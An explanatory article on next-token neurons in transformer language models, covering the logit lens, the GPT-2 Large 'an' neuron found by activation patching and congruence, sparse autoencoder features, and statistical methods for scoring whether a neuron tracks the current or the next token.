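# Neurons that track the next token in the late layers of language models

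## What is the difference between reading the input and predicting the next token?

A language model takes text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, also called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The hidden units of the MLPs are the model's neurons, which number from tens of thousands in a small model to millions in a large one.

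To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and look for something they share. Often the shared feature is obvious, such as the word "apple" or a medical subject. But some neurons fire on passages that seem unrelated until the researcher checks the token that follows, which is much the same each time. These are called next-token neurons because the next token describes them better than the token the model has just read. They are puzzling at first because the model has not seen the next token when the neuron fires.

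### One position, from token to probabilities

GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, splits the sentence "She ate an apple" into four tokens. We will follow the second position, "ate".

The model first looks up the embedding of "ate", a learned list of 1,024 numbers, and adds another list that encodes the position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it with a weight matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

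Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) defines the output of one attention head at position i as a weighted sum over positions j ≤ i, with weights that add up to one. So at "ate", a head can draw only on "She" and "ate" itself. The MLP block then works on that position alone, and the next layer repeats both steps.

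After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the 1,024 numbers into 50,257 scores, one per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates them and divides by their total, which gives probabilities. Since every block only ever adds to the stream, the logits are themselves a sum:

logits = W_U · (embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs)

This leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block and again before the unembedding. With that caveat, anyone with the weights can work out how much a single component raised or lowered a single token's logit.

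### What one neuron computes

For GPT-2, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the MLP equation, which for one neuron comes to this:

activation: a = σ(w_in · x + b)

contribution to the residual stream: a × w_out

Here x is the normalised residual stream, w_in and w_out are the neuron's input and output weights, and b is a bias. The nonlinearity σ is GELU, which stays close to zero for negative numbers and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer, and the MLP's output is the sum of their contributions plus a constant vector.

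Suppose w_in · x is 3 and the bias is −1. The activation is GELU(2), about 1.95, so the neuron adds 1.95 times w_out to the stream. If w_out has a dot product of 0.5 with the unembedding vector for "an", the logit of "an" rises by about 0.98. Ignoring normalisation, this multiplies the odds of "an" by about 2.7 against any token whose logit did not change.

Neurons in every layer of the model have this form, reading through w_in and writing through w_out. Any neuron can therefore be described by its input or its output, and calling it an output neuron means that the output description is shorter and more accurate. Input-centred research studies what makes a neuron fire, output-centred research studies what its firing does, and a smaller body of work compares the two.

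Llama, OLMo and Gemma use a slightly different neuron, with a third weight vector for a gate. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write its contribution as

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

Swish is a smooth function shaped roughly like GELU, which Gemma uses instead. A GPT-2 neuron can push strongly only in the direction of w_out, while a gated neuron can push strongly in that direction or the opposite one, depending on the signs of the two dot products.

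### The neuron fires at t, the next token sits at t+1

A transformer's output at each position predicts the token at the following position. The vector that starts out representing "ate" must end up encoding a distribution over the token after it. If a neuron fires at position t, the current token is the one at t, which the model has just read, and the next token is the one at t+1 in the text. The predicted token is the one the model ranks first at t, and it may well differ from the next token. For example, if the text continues "She ate" with "an", the model could easily rank "a" above "an".

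When researchers run a model over a finished text, the next token is already in the file, and the computer processes all the positions together. But causal masking, the restriction to j ≤ t, keeps token t+1 out of everything the neuron at t receives, so no neuron can detect the next token. If a neuron's activity at t correlates with a particular token at t+1, the correlation must come from what the model has computed from the text up to t, which is a prediction. Such a neuron should therefore sometimes be wrong, for example by firing where "an" was likely but "a" came next.

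The prediction behind such a match can be very crude. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. At best, it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A neuron that only recognised "Barack" would also fire before "Obama" most of the time, so a match with the next token would not by itself show that the neuron is better described as predicting "Obama" than as recognising "Barack".

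### The logit lens

A late neuron that predicts "an" needs something in the residual stream that points to "an". One way to look for it is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, as if this were the final layer, and shows which tokens score highest.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the lens often showed nonsense at the earliest layers. It then showed shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and around the middle layers a fairly good guess that later layers refined. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" as the continuation at one stage and settled on the correct "oregressive" in later layers. So by the later layers, the stream at position t often holds a readable guess at token t+1, and a neuron's input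 weights can detect that guess as they would anything else in the stream.

The lens shows only part of the information the model carries. In one test, the text repeated a phrase, which made "plasma" the obvious next word, yet "plasma" became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. The model must have carried the information up to that point in a form that the lens does not turn into the right token.

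Multiplying the unembedding matrix W_U by a neuron's output weights w_out gives one number per vocabulary token. This number, called the neuron's logit effect, is how much the neuron's firing directly raises or lowers that token's logit. Gurnee and colleagues treat the logit effect as an approximation. For a neuron in the last layer, only the final normalisation comes between w_out and the logits, but for an early neuron the calculation leaves out everything that later layers do with its contribution.

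### A neuron for "apple" and a neuron for "an"

A neuron that reads the input might fire on the word "apple", while one that predicts the next token might fire just before the word "an". Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons of the first type in GPT-2 medium, mostly in the first two layers. They named them unigram neurons, and each fires roughly if and only if the current token is one particular word or part of a word. One well-studied GPT-2 neuron is of the second type and fires when "an" is about to come. The passages below are invented, but they are laid out the way researchers usually see a neuron's activity, with the firing token marked.

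| Neuron | Text before | Marked token (t) | Next token (t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "apple" | She baked an | apple | pie |
| "apple" | He dropped the | apple | and |
| "apple" | They planted an | apple | tree |
| "an" | She | ate | an |
| "an" | He trained | as | an |
| "an" | It took me half | of | an |
| "an" | The two sides | signed | an |

The marked tokens are enough to show the pattern for the first neuron, the "apple" neuron. The second neuron's marked tokens are two verbs and two function words. Someone who looked only at them might write "verbs and prepositions", or conclude that the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Its pattern is obvious one column further right, where the entries for the "apple" neuron look unrelated.

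Gerstner and Schütze describe a gated neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. Its output weights lie close to the unembedding vector for "again", and its gate and input weights point roughly the opposite way. When the residual stream already points towards "again", both dot products are negative. Swish of a negative number is slightly negative, so the product of the two terms is positive and the neuron adds to "again". Among the tokens where both dot products are negative, about 17% of the total, the strongest activations often fall on "once", with "again" as the next token. Someone who looked only at the token marked in the display would take this for a "once" neuron. Gerstner and Schütze's display also includes the two tokens after the marked one, so the reader can see the "again" that follows.

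Even this neuron can be only partly interpreted. In its most common state, which covers about 68% of tokens, the gate is positive and the second product is negative, so the neuron suppresses "again". The strongest examples of this state usually come before an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern when the second product is positive, whatever the sign of the gate.

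### Features from sparse autoencoders

A neuron is not the only unit one can describe in these two ways. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report one that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the MLP's vector of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

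x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Each d_i is a fixed direction, called an SAE feature, and f_i(x) is the strength of that direction on the current input. A penalty during training keeps most of the f_i at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. In a blind comparison, their annotator could form no hypothesis about the median neuron, but had a confident one for the median sample of a feature's activity. Researchers still use neurons as a unit, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neurons describe a model's workings as sparsely as SAE features do.

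Features also have an input side and an output side. One feature in the one-layer model fired most strongly on "the" in mathematical text. A list of its top examples would show only "the" and suggest a feature for that word. But the feature also fired on "special" and "this", and it raised the logits of words like "denominator" and "latter". In all these places, the rest of a mathematical noun phrase comes next. Top examples can therefore mislead when they look uniform, as well as when they look unrelated. Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of activation strengths for a related reason, which is that many neurons that seem to respond to one thing at their strongest activations respond to several things at weaker ones.

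### Sensory and motor neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compare neurons that mainly act on the output to motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive muscles. The idea of "action" mechanisms comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a set of informal research notes that distinguish features representing properties of the input from features that are closer to actions. Ferrando and colleagues also compare neurons in late layers to motor neurons, and they compare those in early layers to sensory neurons.

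The comparison to sensory and motor neurons is a useful way to remember which description to try first, but the wiring is different. In an animal, sensory neurons are attached to the sense organs, and motor neurons are separate cells attached to the muscles. In a transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to the same residual stream. So the "an" neuron still has a trigger that researchers need to find, and the "apple" neuron still writes something when it fires. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that neurons like the "apple" neuron extend the token's embedding, adding detail about the word for later layers to use.

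## How was a neuron for the word "an" found in GPT-2?

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word. GPT-2 produces one token at a time, so it has to produce the article before that word. In 2023, Joseph Miller and Clement Neo spent a 48-hour hackathon looking for the part of the model that determines which article it produces, and submitted the result as *We Discovered An Neuron*. They traced much of this behavior to a single neuron in GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters and 36 layers (numbered 0 to 35). They later extended the work to other tokens.

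### The apple tree and the lemon tree

Miller and Neo first needed a text after which the model would predict " an" as the most likely next token. The leading space is part of the token, and GPT-2 has a separate token "an", without the space, that is rarely a word on its own. Such a text was surprisingly hard to find, so they gave up on GPT-2 Small and switched to GPT-2 Large. They guessed that smaller models predict " a" instead because it is much more frequent.

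The prompt that worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". GPT-2 Large gives " an" a 64% probability of coming next. Without the first sentence, the model predicts other continuations, such as "picked up".

They then made a second prompt by changing "apple" to "lemon", which makes the model predict " a". Because the prompts differ in only one word, any difference in the model's activations must come from that word.

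### Patching the layers

Miller and Neo began with the logit lens, computing the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" after each layer in the run on the apple prompt. The difference moved towards " a" over the first 30 or so layers, then jumped towards " an" after the MLP of layer 31. They guess that the earlier layers mostly determine that an article comes next, which favours the more common one, " a".

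The lens shows where the balance changed on one prompt. To find out which components respond to "apple" as opposed to "lemon", they used activation patching, which goes like this:

1. Run the apple prompt (the clean run) and save the activations.
2. Run the lemon prompt (the corrupted run), but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output moves towards " an".

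The score is the share of the logit difference that the patch recovers:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit for " an" minus the logit for " a" is +2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. A patch that brings the difference to 0 recovers 2 of the 4 points, or 50%. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that lowers the difference further scores below 0. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other measures because components that raise both candidates equally don't affect it. Here, those are the components that predict an article without favoring " an" or " a".

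The two MLP layers that stood out were layer 0, which matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, and layer 31, which recovered 49%. Attention layer 26 seemed to move information about "apple" to the position of "picked".

Patching layer 31 recovers only half, even though the lens showed a large jump there. Miller and Neo were not sure why, but they suggested that in the lemon run the MLP of layer 33 adds a lot to " a", and that the patch hardly changes this. The two methods also measure different things, since the lens shows everything layer 31 adds on the apple prompt, while patching picks up only what changes between "apple" and "lemon".

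### One neuron does as well as its layer

Neurons in the same MLP layer do not feed into one another, so Miller and Neo could patch them one at a time. Restoring neuron 892 of layer 31 recovered 50% of the logit difference, slightly more than restoring the whole layer did.

This is possible because patching the whole layer swaps in the contributions of all 5,120 neurons at once, and some of these push towards " a". If neuron 892 adds 50 points and the whole layer adds 49, the other 5,119 neurons together contribute about −1. This subtraction is only approximate, since normalisation and later layers do not respond in exact proportion. We can't tell from the two totals whether the other neurons are all nearly irrelevant to the choice or whether many of them matter and cancel out.

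Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same difficulty with attention heads, some of which consistently make the right answer less likely. A researcher who finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can seem to have explained the whole behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can at least detect harmful components.

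The 50% figure also needs careful interpretation because, in the example with +2 and −2, a 50% recovery leaves the two articles tied. Neel Nanda points out in *how to think about activation patching* that a patch could score 50% on symmetrical prompts like these just by removing the model's preference for the wrong answer. Miller and Neo acknowledged that neuron 892 might work by suppressing " a", or by writing something that a later neuron turns into a higher logit for " an". Patching alone could not rule out these possibilities, so they also looked at the neuron's output weights.

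Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one also tests only whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that testing whether it is necessary requires patching in the opposite direction, which here means putting the lemon activation into the apple run. The hackathon entry included a test labelled ablation, but one judge, who signed as Neel in the feedback on *We Discovered An Neuron*, objected that it flipped the sign of the activation instead of removing it. GPT-2's neurons are never strongly negative, so flipping the sign may break the model for unrelated reasons. The same judge found the patching results convincing and the rest of the entry's evidence weaker.

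### Ten million tokens

A single pair of prompts cannot show what a neuron does in ordinary text. Miller and Neo first looked at the neuron's 20 strongest activations in Neuroscope, an online collection of the text that most strongly activates each neuron, and found that the next token was " an". They then ran the model on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. At each position they recorded the neuron's activation and whether " an" was the model's top prediction. They grouped the positions into narrow activation bands and plotted how often " an" was the top prediction in each band.

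The model predicted " an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, with some noise, and almost always did so above an activation of about 10. Some of this rise is a direct effect of the neuron, which raises the logit of " an" when it fires. The noise suggests that other parts of the model also contribute to the prediction.

Across the whole dataset, " an" occurred about 12,000 times, but the model predicted it only about 1,500 times. So in at least 10,500 of the places where " an" came next, the model had ranked another token first. Miller and Neo describe this as systematic under-prediction, but even a perfectly calibrated model would show some of it when only the top-ranked token is counted. Suppose the model correctly gives " a" a 50% probability and " an" 10% at each of ten positions. On average, " an" will come next at one of them, but the model will never rank it first.

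The plot therefore relates the neuron's activation to the token the model predicts. A neuron's activation could track the model's predictions of " an" very closely and still be low before most actual occurrences of " an" in the text.

### Congruence

To see how the neuron affects the output, Miller and Neo took the dot product of its output weights with the unembedding vector for " an", which in GPT-2 is also the token's embedding. They called this dot product the neuron's congruence with the token. It is the token's entry in the neuron's logit effect.

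Neuron 892 had a much higher congruence with " an" than with random tokens such as " any" and " had". Across the whole vocabulary, only a few tokens stood out, including "An", " An" and "an". So the neuron adds something close to the embedding of " an" to the residual stream, which directly raises the " an" logit. This makes it unlikely that the 50% came only from damage to " a". No other neuron had nearly as high a congruence with " an", though a few scored fairly high and may account for some of the noise in the plot.

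One reader asked why Miller and Neo had not used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. They replied that length matters, because an output vector 100 times as long moves the logit 100 times as far. The reader's point was that the length is partly arbitrary. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves its effect almost unchanged when it fires strongly, yet halves its congruence. Congruence measures how far a neuron moves the logit per unit of activation, so a neuron with lower congruence can still contribute more if it fires more strongly.

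### The search for clean pairs

If congruence could identify the "an" neuron, it might also identify neurons for other tokens. Miller and Neo first found the most congruent neuron for each token and measured how much its congruence exceeded that of the second most congruent neuron. A large difference should mean that the top neuron is the one the model uses for that token.

The search matched neuron 1921 of layer 28 to " though", but its plot was much messier than the one for " an". The neuron also promoted " however", so cases where it fired and " however" ranked first were counted as misses. The search had ensured that no other neuron was as good a match for " though", but it had not ruled out that this neuron matched other tokens well too.

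The second search kept only pairs in which the neuron and the token are each other's best match, then multiplied the two leads. The congruences below are invented to show the difference.

| | " though" | " however" | "i" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Neuron B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Neuron C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 |

The first method ranks " though" first, because neuron A's score for that token is 2.5 higher than neuron B's, while neuron C's lead for "i" is only 2.3. But neuron A's score for " though" is just 0.2 higher than its score for " however", so its combined score is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. For neuron C, "i" has a lead of 2.3 both over other neurons and over other tokens, which gives a combined score of about 5.3.

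In GPT-2 Large, the token "i" and neuron 4142 of layer 33 had the highest score. Miller and Neo made the same plot for the five highest-scoring pairs, and in all five the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the prediction of its token. One of the five tokens was "an" without the leading space, which has its own neuron in layer 34.

These are the five highest-scoring pairs in the model, and Miller and Neo did not compare them with middle- or low-scoring pairs. The result shows that very high scores can go with clean behaviour, but not how well congruence predicts behaviour for other neurons. Miller and Neo said they did not know whether congruence measures how far a neuron predicts a token. Several less congruent neurons might predict a token together, or attention heads might predict it. A neuron might also raise the logits of rival tokens, and a later layer might cancel what it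 writes.

Miller and Neo also found a group of odd tokens that had very high congruence with their best-matching neurons. At first a single neuron in the last layer seemed responsible, but the same tokens also ranked near the top for many other neurons. They tentatively attributed this to hubness, the tendency of a few vectors in a high-dimensional space to lie close to many others. A hub token can top a neuron's list without having any special connection to that neuron.

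### How the model knows that "an" is coming

The neuron does not explain how GPT-2 works out that a vowel is coming, and Miller and Neo said they had no full answer. They measured how well the residual stream lined up with the neuron's input weights. The match began to build at around layer 16, and no single layer stood out as the cause. The input weights point towards " an", so Miller and Neo concluded that the neuron at least partly boosts an existing signal. Later work has looked at the attention heads that drive such neurons.

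Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied the same choice between "a" and "an" in the Qwen-3 models, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", which GPT-2 Small had also favoured. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

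Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but reproduce an MLP's output from its input. They found that features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", were already active before the article. Removing these features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely where the model had failed to predict it. The effect was much weaker when they froze all the other features, so the planned noun must act partly through features that promote "a" or "an". Neuron 892 may be the last step in a similar chain, but Miller and Neo did not trace one.

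### What the case proves

Patching neuron 892 shifts GPT-2 Large's prediction considerably from " a" toward " an" on one carefully built pair of prompts. In general text, the neuron fires most strongly where the model predicts " an", and its output weights point toward that token. These three checks are fairly separate and could easily have disagreed, and Nanda regards them together as better evidence than any one alone. However, all three concern one token in one model, and the patching covers only one family of prompts. The judge named Neel asked for replications in other models, and the panel gave the entry 2.8 out of 5 for generality.

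The case gave researchers a method. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) introduced the term "next-token neurons" and scored each neuron by its highest congruence with any token. Gurnee and colleagues used neurons' weights to search GPT-2 models for prediction neurons.

The case also does not show that GPT-2 Large needs neuron 892. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in Llama-3.1-8B can be largely sufficient for a task without being necessary for it. They studied the reverse task, in which the model has just read "an" and must produce a word that starts with a vowel. Six neurons in six layers are enough to produce most of this behavior. To isolate them, Shilov and colleagues switched off the other MLP neurons in those layers, except for four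 that are active on most text. They then measured how much the prediction changed using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.

The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons and 4.56 with none. The strongest neuron alone reduced it to 0.68, so a test of sufficiency would have singled that neuron out. But removing it and keeping the other five left the divergence at no more than 0.07, because the others compensated. Other grammatical choices involve even more neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports a circuit of about 100 for subject-verb agreement.

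## How do you score a neuron against the token that follows?

Miller and Neo set out to find a neuron for " an". Usually, though, a researcher has a neuron and doesn't know which tokens are relevant to it, and GPT-2 medium alone has 98,304 neurons. A useful score therefore has to work without guessing the token in advance. It also has to compare the next token with the current one, since almost any neuron is somewhat more active before some tokens than before others.

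### The share of variance explained

The simplest comparison needs only activations:

1. Run the model on a large body of text. At every position, record the neuron's activation, the current token and the next token.
2. Put all positions with the same current token into one group, and measure how much the activation still varies within the groups.
3. Regroup the same positions by next token and measure again.
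4. Compare the two results.

For either grouping, the score is

share explained = 1 − (Σ n_g σ_g²) / (N σ²)

Here N is the number of positions and σ² is the variance of the activation across all of them. Group g has n_g positions and a variance of σ_g². A share of 1 means the token fully determines the activation, and a share of 0 means every group has the same average.

The table below uses invented activations for a neuron at eight positions.

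| Current token | Next token "an" | Next token "a" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| picked | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| is | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| ate | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| was | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The squared distances of the activations from their overall average of 2 add up to 24. Measured from the average for each current token, they add up to 20, so the current token explains 1 − 20/24, or about 17%, of the variance. Measured from the average for each next token, they add up to 6, so the next token explains 75%, which makes this a next-token neuron judging by its activations.

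Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this test with only two groups, the positions where a label is true and those where it is false:

variance reduction = 1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

Here v is the activation, y is the label (1 for true, 0 for false), and β is the share of positions where the label is true. For the label "the next token is 'an'", β is 0.5. The variance of v is 0.75 among the positions where the label is true, 0.75 among those where it is false, and 3 overall, so the score is again 75%. The best label that names a single current token scores only 11%.

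Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred such tests. Some labels came from the token's spelling, such as whether it contains a digit, and others from software that tags parts of speech. A label can cover a whole set of tokens, which suits a neuron that responds to any year or any plural. After finding a neuron that responded to a comma one token back, the team reran their single-token tests with the labels shifted by one, so that each position carried the label of the previous token. They found many previous-token neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6. Shifting the labels in the opposite direction gives a test for next-token neurons.

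Variance is one of several possible measures. *TopK Language Models* (2025) adds up a neuron's activation on each current token, turns the totals into shares, and takes their entropy, which is low when a few tokens account for most of the activation. In the invented example, the totals for the four current tokens are 4, 4, 6 and 2, so the entropy is 1.9 bits out of a possible 2. For the two next tokens, it is 0.54 bits out of a possible 1. One drawback is that the formula divides by the size of the corpus, not by how often each token occurs, so a very common token can take a large share even if the neuron responds to it weakly.

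Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured how much information whole layers carry about the current and next tokens. They sorted the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters and computed the mutual information between cluster and token, which is how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the token. In their language model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose.

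### Lookup tables and simulated neurons

The largest early effort to score neurons used written descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, worked at OpenAI on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the procedure before testing changes to it:

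1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description to a simulator, also GPT-4, which predicts the neuron's activation on each token of text that played no part in step 2.
4. Take the correlation between the predicted and the real activations as the score.

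OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and that scores were generally lower in deeper layers. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons with GPT-3.5 as the simulator, GPT-4's descriptions scored about 0.12 on average.

A low score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Bills and colleagues used a token-lookup table, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes on the paper. The table stores the neuron's average activation on each token and predicts that average wherever the token occurs. This groups activations by current token, so if we test the table on the same text that supplied the averages, the squared correlation equals the share of activation variance that the current token explains. The invented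 neuron would score 0.41 with a current-token table and 0.87 with a next-token table. A correlation of 0.8, which OpenAI used to select its best descriptions, corresponds to 64% of the variance.

The table is also cheap, because it needs no second language model. EleutherAI, a research group, put the cost of earlier description methods at about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features, against $1,300 for its own pipeline. The table can help researchers find neurons worth a closer look. Dan Mossing of the OpenAI team compared neurons with their token baselines and found some with less obvious behaviour, including some for similes.

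A neuron's poor score against the current token is not evidence that it tracks the next one. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested lookup tables that predict a neuron's activation from the current token, using a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. For each neuron, ten of its 20 strongest text examples were used to build a table of the highest activation seen for each token, and the other ten were used to test it. An activation above half the neuron's maximum counted as a firing. In the last layer, the table caught 81% of the firings on average, but only 20% of the firings it predicted were real. So the neurons mostly fired on tokens already in the table, but only in some contexts. The relevant context could be a topic, an earlier word or an upcoming token, and a table based only on the current token cannot show which.

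Foote and colleagues' second table also required the five preceding tokens to match. In the last layer, 86% of the firings it predicted were real, but it predicted only 26% of all real firings, because an exact sequence of that length rarely recurs. Requiring more of the preceding text to match therefore greatly reduces coverage. Grouping by next token needs just one extra token, and that token can stand for many different contexts in which the model would predict it.

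### Descriptions based on the next token

Bills and colleagues also experimented with next-token explanations, but their main procedure focused on the tokens where the neuron fired. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler ways of presenting the excerpts, bracketing the strongly activating tokens, listing them after the text, or both. With GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, the plain list raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the formats performed about equally well. None of the four listed the tokens that followed, though a reader could still find them in the excerpts.

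Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a later method for Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse the features of language models. This method gives the labelling model a separate list of the tokens that come immediately after each of the feature's strongest activations. If the labelling model finds a pattern in the list, it answers "say" followed by the pattern. According to the settings of Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, it also receives 24 tokens around each of these activations and the ten tokens whose logits the feature raises most.

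Lin's example is a transcoder feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The older method, based on Bills and colleagues' work, labelled it "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet writing the label. The new method produced "say 8", because "8" followed the strongest activation in every case. The feature's top logits had nothing to do with the number 8, so in this case the link to "8" was visible in the list of next tokens but not in the output direction.

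A label like "say 8" is not yet a score. One way to turn the list into a number is to borrow a measure from Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. They looked for SAE features that respond to a single current token, among 3.9 million features in six models. For each feature they took the top 20 activating tokens and computed two numbers:

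- Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places taken by the most frequent token, with variants in capitalisation and spacing counted together.
- The gap ratio is (v₁ − v₂)/v₁, where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activation values.

If we compute purity on the tokens that follow, a perfect "say 8" feature scores 1.

Any count based on such numbers depends heavily on the cut-offs. In GPT-2 Small, Cho and colleagues found 7,171 single-token features with a gap of at least 0.2 and a purity of at least 0.5. Raising the cut-offs to 0.3 and 0.6 left 4,227, and also requiring the token to begin a word left 364. With cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.7, 148 remained. Anyone counting next-token neurons would also need to state the cut-offs used.

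### Actual, predicted or probable?

The actual next token is the easiest target, and the neuron has no influence on it. But it can make a very good prediction neuron look poor. Suppose a neuron's activation is exactly proportional to the probability the model gives to "an", which is 60% at half the positions and 20% at the rest. If these probabilities are accurate, grouping by whether "an" actually follows explains only 17% of the variance. The rest arises because "an" often fails to appear where it was likely and sometimes appears where it was not, rather than from noise in the neuron.

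Grouping by the predicted token would explain 100% here, assuming that "an" ranks first only when its probability is 60%. Miller and Neo used the predicted token in their plot of the "an" neuron. This target has the opposite weakness because it ignores every token ranked below the first. If "a" always ranked first, the predicted token would explain nothing about the neuron, however much the probability of "an" varied.

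The full predicted distribution avoids both problems, but it has about 50,000 probabilities at each position, so some combination of them will fit almost any neuron on a limited sample. It is also somewhat circular, as in Miller and Neo's plot, because a late neuron's output affects the model's predictions. A sensible order is to begin with the actual next token, then use the model's probability for the few tokens that stand out.

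### Rare tokens fit by chance

A token that occurs once in the sample forms a group with no variance inside it, so if every token occurred once, both groupings would explain 100% of the variance in any neuron's activity. More generally, splitting N positions at random into G groups explains (G − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance on average. In the invented example, four groups of current tokens would explain 43% by chance, so the 17% they do explain is no evidence that the current token matters. The two groups of next tokens explain 75%, far more than the 14% expected by chance.

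The comparison is fairer in running text than in this example. Every token except the first and last serves once as the current token and once as the next, so grouping by current token and grouping by next token give groups of almost exactly the same sizes. Chance then raises both numbers by a similar amount, which makes each too high but keeps the comparison useful.

To guard against overfitting, the researcher computes the neuron's average activation for each next token on one set of documents and uses those averages to predict activations on another. Foote and colleagues split their examples for this reason. The two sets should not share documents, because a document tends to repeat its own names and phrases. A search through hundreds of labels also needs held-out text, because the best label will fit partly by luck.

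Another option is to leave out rare tokens, though this misses any neuron that anticipates one. Voita and colleagues gathered 5 million occurrences, then kept only positions where both tokens were among the 1,000 most frequent. Even with this filter, they warned that mutual information is difficult to estimate from finite samples, and they relied on other measures for the rest of their analysis.

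### Common word pairs

The most serious problem comes from pairs like "Barack Obama", where a neuron that only recognises the first token also scores well against the next token. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 4 on every "Barack" and 0 everywhere else. In 1,000 invented positions, "Barack" occurs 100 times, and "Obama" follows it 90 times. "Obama" also follows other tokens 10 times. The current token explains all of the variance in the neuron's activation, but whether the next token is "Obama" still explains 79%, more than the next token explained for the "an" neuron. If "Obama" followed every "Barack" and no other token, both would explain 100%.

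Such pairs are common in real text, partly because tokenizers split words. In one automatic labelling record on Neuronpedia, the strongest tokens included "Sho" and "Pak", and the tokens after them included "oting" and "Tong". The labelling model joined these into "Shooting" and the name "Pak Tong", and suggested that the neuron detects the beginnings of common phrases and names. The neuron could equally be described as predicting how they end. Units that respond to common sequences may be widespread. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features centre on the most frequent short sequences in the input, with the most common tokens each taking up a whole feature.

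We can separate the two descriptions by holding the current token fixed. When the current token is "Barack", the neuron above is equally active whether or not "Obama" follows, so the next token doesn't help explain its activation. In contrast, when the current token is "picked", the "an" neuron's activation is 4 if "an" follows and 0 if "a" follows. Its activation is also higher before "an" for each of the other three words.

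To pool this test over many current tokens, a researcher can subtract each current token's average activation from the neuron's activations on that token, then group the remainders by next token. In the invented example, the next token explains 90% of the remaining variation. The "Barack" neuron has no variation left after the subtraction.

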